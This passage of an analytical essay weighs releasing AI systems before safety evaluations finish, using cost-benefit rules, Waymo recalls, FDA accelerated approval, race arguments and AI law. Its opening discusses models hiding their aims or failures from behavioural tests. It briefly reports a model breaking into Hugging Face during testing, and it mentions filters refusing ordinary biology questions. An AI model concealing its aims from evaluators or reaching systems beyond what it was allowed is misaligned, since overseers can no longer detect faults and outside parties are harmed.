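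Barak complained that apparently nothing would change participants' minds. One participant then named two results that would at least shift their expectations. The first was models almost never failing safety tests on tasks within their abilities, and the second was researchers fully explaining how the smallest version of GPT-2 works internally. Another participant warned against the first, because a developer that aims for a failure rate of zero may achieve it by hiding failures. The second avoids this problem because researchers would examine the model's internal workings instead of its behaviour. Harms points out that researchers can already make crude checks of this kind for deception.

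A delay therefore helps only if someone uses it to gather evidence that could reveal the fault. If a model hides its aims equally well in tests and in use, three more weeks of behavioural tests will teach its developer very little. In that case t, the chance that the remaining tests reveal the harm, is close to zero, and so is s. The developer has to decide whether to release the model based on its initial estimate of the danger and how much damage it could accept.

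The objection from hidden failures is thus a better argument for withholding such a system until a different kind of evidence exists than for merely finishing the planned tests before release. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and want governments to stop anyone from building one. People who think concealment is unlikely can reject that conclusion, but they still can't use a release without visible problems as evidence against a fault that wouldn't have shown itself.

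thezvi takes a position between theirs and OpenAI's. He supports iterative deployment for present systems with proper precautions, and he thinks developers can be bolder when they keep a model on their own servers, where they have more ways to respond. His condition is that developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". A developer that would explain away every failure learns nothing from release that could protect the public, however closely it watches.

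## What does delay cost, and how can it be weighed against harm?

Waiting for a test that could reveal a fault is not worthwhile if the delay would do more harm than the fault. Supporters of early release therefore point to what people lose while a finished system goes unused. Those losses are real, but "the cost of delay" covers several kinds of loss, and some fall only on the developer.

### Who loses when a release is late

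The most obvious loss from delay is the use people would have made of the system, and its size depends on what they can use in the meantime. If a translator's daily work takes eight hours by hand, six with the current model and five with the new one, she works one hour longer for each day of delay, because she already has the current model.

Delaying a release can harm people who would never use the system. A model that finds security flaws can help software companies fix them before criminals exploit them, so withholding it leaves everyone who relies on that software exposed for longer. But a general release would give attackers the same ability at the same time. A developer can avoid much of the harm from delay by giving the model to defenders first.

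Delay also postpones what the developer would have learned from users. This is a loss to society if those lessons would have made this system or later ones safer, but a much smaller one if the developer could have learned the same things from a trial with a hundred users.

Losing business to competitors mostly hurts the developer. A customer who would have paid the developer $20 may instead pay a rival $20 for an equally good product, and lose nothing. Society loses only if the rival's product is worse or more dangerous. If a company says a delay costs it $5 million a day, the loss to society may therefore be $2 million a day, or almost nothing.

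### A rule for comparing delay with harm

A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, puts both sides in money. The developer should finish testing first if

c·p·L > B·τ.

On the right, B is the benefit society loses per day of delay and τ is the number of days. On the left, p is the chance that the system has a serious fault, c is the chance that the remaining tests would find it (t in the extension of Gans's model), and L is the harm the fault would do after release. L equals the daily harm multiplied by the time taken to detect and correct the fault, plus any residual harm.

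Suppose the remaining tests take 20 days and each day of delay costs society $2 million, so that waiting costs $40 million. There is a 5% chance that the system has a serious fault, and a 50% chance that the tests would find it. The fault would do $10 million of harm a day, and people would need ten days to notice and correct it, so the total harm would be $100 million. Waiting then prevents 0.5 × 0.05 × $100 million, or $2.5 million, of harm on average. This is less than the $40 million cost of waiting, so the developer should release the system before the tests are finished.

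Waiting would break even if L were $1.6 billion. That could happen if the fault left $1.5 billion of residual harm in addition to the $100 million, or if it left no residual harm but ran for 160 days. Robodebt's false debts went on for more than four years, so 160 days is not extreme.

The duration in the rule has to be an average, which can be far from the typical case. If 90% of faults last ten days and 10% last 1,000 days, the average is 109 days. Waiting would then prevent about $27 million of harm, compared with $2.5 million for a duration of ten days. A developer that estimates the duration from the faults it remembers correcting will probably use a number close to ten.

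These figures assume that testing stops at launch. If the developer releases the system and keeps testing, by day 20 the tests will expose any fault they can find. Even if correction takes another ten days, a fully reversible fault does at most $300 million of harm, and waiting prevents at most $7.5 million. This is a good argument for early release, provided the developer finishes the tests and little harm remains after the correction.

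B is hard to estimate too. Systems usually gain users over time, so the benefit on launch day may be small. But if a late launch delays all later growth in use by 20 days, the loss by the time a successor replaces the system is the benefit of its last 20 days, when it has the most users. If use quickly catches up to where it would have been, the loss is closer to an estimate based on the launch-day benefit.

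### What one sum of money hides

To include deaths in the rule, we need to give them a dollar value. The US transport department used $13.7 million per death avoided in 2024, based on what people will pay or accept for small changes in their own risk. At that value, the $1.5 billion of residual harm in the example corresponds to about 110 deaths. There is a 2.5% chance that a fault exists and the tests would find it, so the rule treats 2.7 expected deaths as about equal to 20 days of the product's benefits. Governments make similar comparisons when deciding which roads to improve. But the department's figure describes risks that people weigh for themselves, and it doesn't follow that a company may impose the same risk on strangers to launch a product three weeks sooner.

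Totals also don't show who gains and who loses. A $40 million benefit might consist of $2 for each of 20 million users, while $30 million of expected harm falls on a few hundred families. Under the rule, the release is justified even if no one compensates those families. A developer could at least calculate the totals separately for users, who chose the system, and for people who had no say.

The rule is also hard to apply to very unlikely disasters, because the decision can depend on differences in probability that no one can measure for a new kind of system. Suppose a fault could do $10 trillion of damage and the tests would find it half the time. If the fault's probability is 1 in 100,000, waiting prevents $50 million of expected harm and the developer should wait, but if it is 1 in a million, waiting prevents $5 million and the developer should release. The answer therefore depends on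 the user's guess. Someone who fears such a disaster may do better to ask whether the remaining tests could detect the fault at all, because if c is close to zero, a 20-day wait offers almost no protection, even when L is enormous.

### What a forecast for driverless cars found

The harms of delay and release are easier to compare for driverless cars, because both can lead to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled 500 possible futures to see when driverless cars should go on sale. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these futures.

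| | Early sale | Late sale |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with the average human driver | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% better) | By 2035 | By 2040 |
| Driverless cars account for 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved in the US by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early date saves about 520,000 more lives. Early sale saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures. In the short term, it did so "in nearly all conditions", according to a passage from the study quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The study also tested a 75% threshold.

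These results depend on assumptions about how fast the cars will spread and improve, which RAND says its model takes from the user rather than forecasts. The model's central assumption is that the cars improve mainly by driving, so a larger fleet improves faster. Faster improvement explains only part of the gap between these two futures. From 2040 onwards the cars are about equally safe in both, and early sale saves more lives because more of the cars are already on the road.

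The study is also about delays of decades. Dividing 520,000 lives by 20 years gives about 70 a day, or 1,400 for a 20-day delay. That would be right only if the delay kept adoption 20 days behind for half a century. If driverless cars account for 1% of miles and are 10% safer, they save about 37 lives a year in a country with 37,000 road deaths, so a 20-day delay would mean about two more deaths. The second estimate seems much closer to the truth for a short delay at launch, since buyers in RAND's late scenario adopt the cars faster once they arrive.

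Kalra thought the right date to start selling the cars lay somewhere between the point when they became slightly better than people and a much later one. She warned that if they were sold too early, public anger over one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would. RAND disclosed that her spouse ran a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the study.

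The model assumes that the cars are 10% safer when they go on sale. A developer with unfinished tests doesn't know whether its system is 10% safer or 10% more dangerous. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that proving a car's reliability by test drives alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which could take a test fleet decades. So *The Enemy of Good* supports releasing a system known to be modestly better than what it replaces, but it doesn't explain how to establish that the system is better.

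### What happened on the road

Nine years later, there is a driving record to compare with the forecast. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average local drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out at about 3 crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

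Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, published the data and followed peer-reviewed methods. The comparison group is all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to show much about deaths alone. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, even no deaths in 271 million miles would only show that the true rate is probably below 1.1 per 100 million.

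Waymo estimated that its cars prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days when they were driving just over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, taking them all off the road for 20 days would lead to two or three more such crashes if people drove those miles themselves instead. The increase would be smaller if some people walked or took a bus.

Waymo's record partly contradicts the forecast by Kalra and Groves, who thought it implausible that self-driving cars could improve quickly without widespread use. Waymo's total driverless mileage is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year, yet its cars seem to be far more than 10% safer than human drivers on the streets they serve. The technologies are not quite the same, since RAND's forecast concerned private cars across the country and Waymo runs taxis in a limited number of cities without much snow. Still, Waymo learned a great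 deal from a few thousand cars, which favours starting small over both general release and waiting.

Waymo's recalls show how harm can arise after a system has performed well at first. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, traces one fault to a software release in August 2025. The new version predicted other road users' behaviour differently, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on while its lights were still flashing because the software determined that they were in its way. The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and every car had new software by 17 November. Police had issued twelve citations by then, but nobody had been hit.

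Waymo's apparent eight-week correction may not have worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked the company to keep its cars away from schools when children were arriving and leaving. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

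The district's request shows that a delay can cause only small losses. Waymo would have lost a few hours of business a day on a few streets, and its passengers would have lost a little convenience. The people at risk were children who had not chosen to take part.

Freeways have been a bigger problem. Six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven entered closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted freeway driving both times, the second time within a day. Waymo installed new software in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. In the autumn three cars entered another closed zone, and on 11 November California barred the company from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department noted that the new incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction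 and repairs, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo could stop the behaviour almost immediately by keeping its cars off freeways, but by late November it still had no lasting repair. A company that plans to switch a feature back on will therefore underestimate L if it estimates its correction time from how fast it can switch the feature off.

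The 95% figure can't justify the freeway service, because it comes from other roads. Society also kept the benefits of the rest of the service when freeway rides were withdrawn, since the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the taxis kept running on surface streets. Street driving and freeway driving need separate values of p, L and B. The newspaper also found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in 2025 as its fleet grew, even though its crash rate per mile was falling. The falling rate is a good sign for the technology, but a new fault would now affect many more cars at once than it would have in a small fleet.

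### Where the comparison with cars fails

A human driver is an obvious standard for a driverless taxi, and the authorities already count crashes. A general-purpose AI model does thousands of jobs, and for most of them nobody counts failures or knows how often people made the same mistakes without it. A developer can't currently say that its new chatbot gives harmful advice 82% less often than the friends, websites and older chatbots that users would otherwise consult, so B is largely a guess.

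A car crash is also visible and happens in one place, while wrong advice from an AI model may go unnoticed for months. The worst outcomes differ even more, because a faulty car endangers only the people near it, but a model could help someone make a pathogen. Waymo owns its cars and can change all of them within days, much as a developer can change a model on its own servers. The comparison fails for open-weight models, because the developer can't change copies that others have downloaded.

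Finally, in road safety, people can die from either early release or delay. RAND's argument is persuasive because delaying a better car leads directly to deaths. Some AI systems are similar, such as one that spots strokes on brain scans. But delaying a model that writes better emails mainly loses people time and money, so its developer can't use 37,000 road deaths to justify releasing it early.

### Medicines approved on early evidence

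Medicine has a longer record of releasing drugs before the final test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate, an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or better.

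When accelerated approval works, patients get effective drugs years earlier. Beaver and colleagues (2018) reviewed 93 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs in *A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval*. By 2017, companies had confirmed the benefit in 51 cases, after a median of 3.4 years. If the FDA had required that evidence first, patients would have waited roughly that long for the drugs, and many with advanced cancer would have died before then. In another 37 cases the required trials were unfinished, and the other five approvals had been withdrawn.

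Results after longer follow-up are less favourable. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, all more than five years old. The FDA had converted 29 into regular approvals, companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still undecided. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. The FDA converted some of the others based on weaker measures, such as the time before a tumour started growing again, so a conversion does not always prove that the early decision was right.

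The confirmatory trials were often late. The US health department's inspector general (2022), in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. For 104, the trials were incomplete, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. A company that is already selling its drug has less reason to hurry, since a bad result can only reduce its sales. Patients are also less willing to join a trial in which they might get a placebo if a doctor can prescribe the drug.

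The drug Makena shows how long correction can take. The FDA approved it in February 2011 to prevent premature births. Eight years later, in 2019, a trial with about 1,700 women found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer objected, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023, four years after the trial result. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure and the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

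This history weakens the argument that a developer can release now and finish its tests afterwards. Drug companies were legally required to finish, under a regulator's supervision, and many were still late. AI developers usually have only their own plan to follow. If the remaining tests would take 20 days before launch but six months after it, because staff have moved on to the next model, the calculation based on at most 30 days of harm no longer holds.

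Accelerated approval is stricter than most early AI releases in other ways too. Before approval, the company has tested the drug's safety in people, and the remaining question is usually how much it helps, whereas an AI developer's unfinished tests may be the safety tests. A patient who takes an unproven drug knows about the illness, has a doctor and bears most of the risk personally, while an AI system's errors can harm people who never used it. Confirmatory trials also normally have a comparison group, which ordinary chatbot use lacks, so a developer may collect a billion conversations without learning whether the chatbot makes its users better off.

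AI developers can repeat many tests within days, whereas cancer researchers have to wait to see how long patients live. But AI models change much faster than drugs. OpenAI released the successor to GPT-6 Astra 75 days after the original, so evidence that took 3.4 years to gather would be about a model that had long since been replaced.

### The argument from rivalry

Developers and governments also defend early release by saying that delay would let a rival get ahead. The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), adopted this argument in an AI strategy issued on 9 January. The strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* observes that the department now treats delay as a strategic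 risk.

The memorandum instructs the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate where they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding, and it sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. Thirty days may be long enough for some testing, since the EU code's 20 business days for most outside evaluations would just fit.

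In the rule, delay costs a steady amount per day, but in a race, an army that fields a decisive system second may lose something it can't recover. This possible loss adds r·V to the cost of delay, where V is the loss from coming second and r is how much the delay raises the chance of it. If V is $1 trillion and a 20-day delay raises the chance by 1 in 10,000, the delay costs an extra $100 million, more than twice the $40 million in the earlier example.

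People who make this argument usually dwell on V, but we can infer little about r from the importance of the race. It depends on whether a 20-day delay would change the result. A delay that long might matter for a defence against an attack already under way, but probably not for a tool that helps staff write reports. Measuring r is also as hard as measuring the probability of a very unlikely disaster. Anyone who includes tiny chances of defeat in the calculation must also include tiny chances of catastrophe.

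The memorandum gives no estimate of either risk, and it applies the same comparison to very different systems. Its seven leading projects include AI models for about three million military and civilian staff, software agents for office work, and agents that support decisions up to and including "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The memorandum's preference for speed is much easier to defend for an office agent, which may waste an afternoon if it misunderstands an instruction. The same kind of mistake in a targeting system may kill the wrong people, and the department can't undo that with a software update.

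The usual reply to the argument from rivalry is that every developer can make it. China's armed forces could make the same argument, and so could two companies competing for the same customers. The table gives made-up values for two such companies, with the developer's result first and the rival's second.

| | Rival finishes its tests | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer finishes its tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
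| **Developer releases early** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer gets more by releasing early. The rival reasons the same way, so each ends up with 2 when both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A RAND newsletter describes research that applies it to the race between the United States and China towards artificial general intelligence. Each country may speed up because it fears the other will, or both may cooperate because they decide that the risks of haste outweigh the advantage of being first.

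The reply shows that the argument from rivalry can't justify both developers releasing early, since both would prefer that both wait. But a developer that waits while its rival releases gets a payoff of only 1, so the reply doesn't show that one developer should wait alone. Someone who accepts the reply should therefore prefer an agreement or a law to a unilateral delay.

The values in the table may also be wrong. If customers punish a faulty launch severely enough, being the only one to release early might be worth 2 instead of 4. A developer that expects its rival to finish testing should then finish too, and the two mainly need to reassure each other that they will. Knowing a rival's plans is valuable in this case, because a false belief that the rival is rushing can be enough to start the race.

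Companies often add that the public is safer if they win because their rival is less careful. This supports early release only if the rival is in fact less careful, the release draws users away from the rival's system, and it doesn't lead the rival to cut its own tests. The last condition is doubtful. If OpenAI did hurry GPT-4o's testing to launch before Google, as some plaintiffs allege, then Google's schedule led OpenAI to test less.

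A testing period that binds both rivals removes most of the problem. If each has to wait 20 days, society still loses 20 days of benefits, but neither side gains a lead and r falls to about zero. A regulator could enforce this between companies in one country. Rival armed forces would each have to check which systems the other is secretly using, and until someone finds a way to do that, a government can't assume that its rival will also wait.

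## Under what conditions is release on partial evaluations defensible?

A developer often lacks the probabilities it needs to compare the harm from delay with the harm from release. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), offers a way to judge a release without those probabilities. Van de Poel regards introducing any technology with little operating experience as an experiment on society, because even careful forecasts miss things. He derives 16 conditions for an acceptable experiment from established rules for medical research on people, such as the Nuremberg Code. The table groups these conditions and compares them with AI releases.

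| Van de Poel's conditions | How AI releases compare |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Often unmet, because the missing tests are another way |
| Monitoring that respects privacy | Possible on the developer's servers, but hardly at all for open weights |
| Ability and willingness to change or stop the experiment | Developers of hosted systems usually have the ability; their willingness varies |
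| Contained risks, gradual scaling and no lock-in | A small trial can meet these; a launch to millions of users rarely does |
| No damage to society's resilience | Depends on whether people keep alternatives |
| A reasonable expectation of social benefit | Usually met |
| Clear responsibilities | Often unclear when a business builds on another company's model |
| Subjects know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw; a democratic body approves it | Users can usually leave; other people usually can't |
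| Protection for vulnerable people and a fair distribution of risks and benefits | Some harm falls on people who get no benefit |
| Reversible harm or, failing that, compensation | Compensation often takes a lawsuit |

The first condition is the hardest for early release to meet. Van de Poel wants people to exhaust the other reasonable ways of learning, such as laboratory and field tests, before they experiment on the public, and finishing an incomplete test is one of those ways. Because the condition covers only reasonable ways, a developer need not spend $500 million on three million long trials, or wait for a test whose result would mean little. But a benefits office that could check its chatbot's appeal deadlines in an afternoon would fail the condition if it released the chatbot without doing so. Release is easier to defend when the unknown is a slow effect on pupils' motivation, which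 only use can reveal.

He requires only that people have reason to expect some social benefit, not that the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, because he thinks nobody knows enough about a new technology to compare the two. Almost any useful chatbot would meet this condition, so the other conditions have to provide most of the protection.

Van de Poel intends each condition as an obligation that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. For example, a government might be right to use a barely tested system to track an outbreak during an epidemic. But he doesn't intend the conditions as a checklist. A developer that meets 12 of the 16 can't call that a pass, because the other four might be the ones that protect people from permanent harm.

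### Consent from people who never use the system

Users give a weak kind of consent when they open a chatbot, because they can stop using it and most know that it makes mistakes. But they can't weigh a risk that the developer hasn't measured. The developer can at least tell them which tests it hasn't finished and what those tests might show.

Other people never get the choice. They include a claimant whose file the benefits office summarises with AI, and a programmer whose code an AI agent attacks. Van de Poel thinks asking each of them for consent wouldn't work, because nobody could identify them all in advance and a single refusal would block a technology that might help millions. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger suggested in an engineering ethics textbook that a group with similar interests could consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel objects that they don't say whether the group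 must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would give each member a veto again, but if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the outvoted members have consented.

He replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. Because a majority might still sacrifice a few people for everyone else's convenience, he also wants those people to have a say in the experiment, a way to leave it, and compensation for irreversible harm.

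The way out is the hardest of these to provide. Mollen (2023) describes a similar problem in "live-in laboratories", whose residents are constantly exposed to experimental technologies and data collection and may have to move house to avoid them. A benefits claimant has even less choice, because no other office handles her claim. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to employees, who may risk their jobs by refusing. In such cases the organisation that runs the system has to create the way out itself. The benefits office could let any claimant ask for a human caseworker without losing her place in the queue.

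The Austin school district acted much like the representative body that van de Poel describes when it asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at certain hours, but it could not require Waymo to do so. Democratic approval protects outsiders only if the body that gives it can also attach conditions and withdraw it.

### Releasing to a few customers

When a question about a model is still open, the simplest precaution is to limit who can use it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected companies and to organisations that maintain widely used software. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic wanted defenders to find those flaws first. Anthropic knew about the danger from its tests but did not yet know whether any safeguards would make such a model safe for everybody.

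GPT-5.6 Sol is a closer example of release on partial evaluations. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a limited preview that began on 26 June at the US government's request. OpenAI had already run more than 700,000 chip-hours of automated attacks on the safeguards, and outside experts continued attacking them while the first customers used the model. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved these customers, who numbered around 20. OpenAI says only that it told the government about their participation.

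OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its filters would interrupt legitimate work, and 20 companies doing real work can find that out quickly. These companies can't show much about misuse, because OpenAI chose customers it trusted. Evidence about misuse has to come from the experts who attack the safeguards on purpose.

Limiting the number of customers also doesn't limit what the developer does with the model. In July, a few weeks after the preview began, Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing. An exposure limit should therefore cover employees and testers as well as customers, and restrict which outside systems the model can reach.

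### Assuming the dangerous result

A developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can also release it with the protections it would need if it were. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could provide that much help. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic considered this result too close to its danger level to rule out the risk, so it applied the ASL-3 protections, including filters for weapons-related conversations and tighter security for the model's weights.

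OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025) as having "High" biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that they could help a novice cause severe harm.

A developer that gives a model a precautionary rating assumes the worst plausible result for the ability test it has not completed. It then needs evidence that its safeguards work, so it must test those instead. This is often a good exchange, because testers can attack a filter thousands of times a day, whereas testing directly whether novices can make a pathogen is slow and dangerous.

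Good safeguards can make it much harder to justify waiting for the remaining tests. In the earlier example comparing delay with harm, waiting 20 days broke even when a fault would do $1.6 billion of harm. If safeguards prevent 90% of the harm, waiting breaks even only when the fault would do $16 billion of harm without them. But a filter that blocks 90% of attempts doesn't prevent 90% of the harm if attackers can keep trying. Someone who makes ten attempts, each with an independent 10% chance of success, has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore reviews a Sol user's other conversations after a filter flags one, which may let it stop a persistent attacker before the tenth attempt.

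Precautionary safeguards protect only against dangers that someone has identified. Filters for biological weapons would have done nothing about GPT-4o's flattery. The developer must also have the stricter protections ready. Anthropic could adopt ASL-3 without proof that Opus 4 needed it, but still had to rule out a need for the next level, ASL-4. The precaution also burdens harmless users whether or not the danger is real, for example when a filter refuses biologists' ordinary questions.

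### Testing harder when nobody can recall the model

Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, because nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI published the model 25 days later.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They retrained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. They trained another to break into deliberately vulnerable programs. Both still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level in biology and cybersecurity. gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open models.

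This kind of test estimates what a capable attacker could do with the published model, so it is much more relevant than testing whether the original refuses bad requests. But Wallace and colleagues could use only the training methods of 2025, and copies of the model will still exist when attackers have better methods. Developers can also justify a long series of small increases in danger by comparing each new model with other open models. If each of ten developers publishes a model that is 5% more dangerous than the last and calls the difference minor, the tenth model is 63% more dangerous than the one they started from.

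OpenAI's delay also shows how reversibility should affect when a model is released. The company had launched hosted models while outside testers were still evaluating them, but it held this model back.

### Human checks that relax in stages

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The trial covers about 190 common medicines and excludes controlled drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the software can renew medicines in that class without a doctor's approval. The company has malpractice insurance for the software.

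The trial meets more of van de Poel's conditions than most AI releases do. It has clear limits, starts with human checks and offers some chance of compensation. A state office approved it under a law that allows temporary regulatory exceptions, so elected politicians at least decided to allow such trials. Patients can still get renewals from their own doctors.

The doctors' reviews substitute for a missing test of how the software performs on real renewals. Doctronic had compared its system's treatment plans with doctors' plans in 500 urgent-care cases and found that they matched 99.2% of the time, but deciding whether to renew a prescription is a different task.

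If doctors find no errors in 250 renewals, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the error rate at 1.2%, or up to 600 errors a year in a class with 50,000 annual renewals. That rate may be acceptable for a skin cream but far too high for a blood thinner. And if only a handful of the 250 renewals are for a medicine whose dose depends on kidney function, the doctors have learned very little about the error rate for that medicine.

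Reviewers miss errors too, as Michigan's staff did with MiDAS's fraud findings. The organisers of a trial could check the reviewers by adding 20 deliberate errors to the cases. If the doctors caught only 12 of them, 250 clean reviews would count as about 150, and the upper bound on the error rate would rise to 2%. The organisers should therefore relax human checks when the results are good enough for the medicine concerned, rather than after a set number of cases.

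### What the law requires before and after release

A duty to test a model is different from a duty to publish the results. A developer can finish every test but publish the results late, or it can publish a report on time that discloses which tests it didn't run. The table shows how the main rules in Europe and the United States treat each duty as of December 2026.

| Rules | Testing before release | Reporting | Powers after release |
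|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Code signatories finish a full risk assessment and find the risks acceptable | To the AI Office by release; the full report may follow up to 15 business days later | The European Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers follow their own published frameworks | Public report before or at release | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
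| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers follow their own published frameworks | Public report before or at release | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal arrangements | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | No general duty to publish | No general power to recall models |

The European code comes closest to requiring finished evaluations. Signatories must complete their assessment of systemic risks before putting one of the most capable models on the market. The 15 extra business days are only for paperwork, and to use them, a developer must give the AI Office an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires every developer of such models to evaluate them.

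Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers support the premise that someone will correct an error, at least for hosted models.

New York requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially changed model, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. California's SB 53 has the same timing. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. But each developer largely decides in its own safety framework which tests to run. A developer whose framework allowed it to finish some tests after launch could probably do so without breaking either law, provided that its report was accurate.

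Both states also require developers to report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives the deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and notes that Illinois will require independent audits from 2027. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the New York deadline runs from when the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. It therefore shortens the time between recognising a problem and reporting it to the state, but not the time it takes to detect one. Infobae adds that large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This duty could matter more than the public report, because the first users of an unfinished model are usually the developer's own staff.

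### The voluntary American system

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary arrangement for early government access. The order states that it does not require a licence or clearance before release. The law firm Taft suggests in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that taking part may become normal anyway. OpenAI agreed to limit its Sol preview two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, so it had reason to take a government request seriously.

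The government finished the voluntary framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but had still not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the arrangement because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the threshold for a dangerous model and decides which models cross it. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. She proposes that independent research centres check the assessments and that the government publish its criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access.

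The public can't give van de Poel's kind of democratic approval to a process whose criteria it can't see, although secret tests can still be good and some details of cyber abilities should stay secret. The federal centre also used to publish some of its model evaluations but has stopped. According to HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a repost of an Associated Press article, the centre has no permanent head and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

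The companies that signed the White House accord in September have also agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. These commitments are useful, but the accord is voluntary, and an auditor who begins work in January can't have checked a model released in November.

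### A specimen release plan

Suppose the benefits office has rebuilt its chatbot and tested every rule it states, including the appeal deadlines. An outside firm still needs six weeks to check 3,000 answers to questions in claimants' own words. The office also wants to test whether claimants understand the answers well enough to act on them, which it can learn only by watching some of them try. A defensible plan for releasing the chatbot before these tests are finished might look like this.

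| Part of the plan | What the office commits to |
|---|---|
| Exposure limit | At most 200 invited claimants a week, none with a deadline in the next 14 days. Everyone can still telephone a caseworker. |
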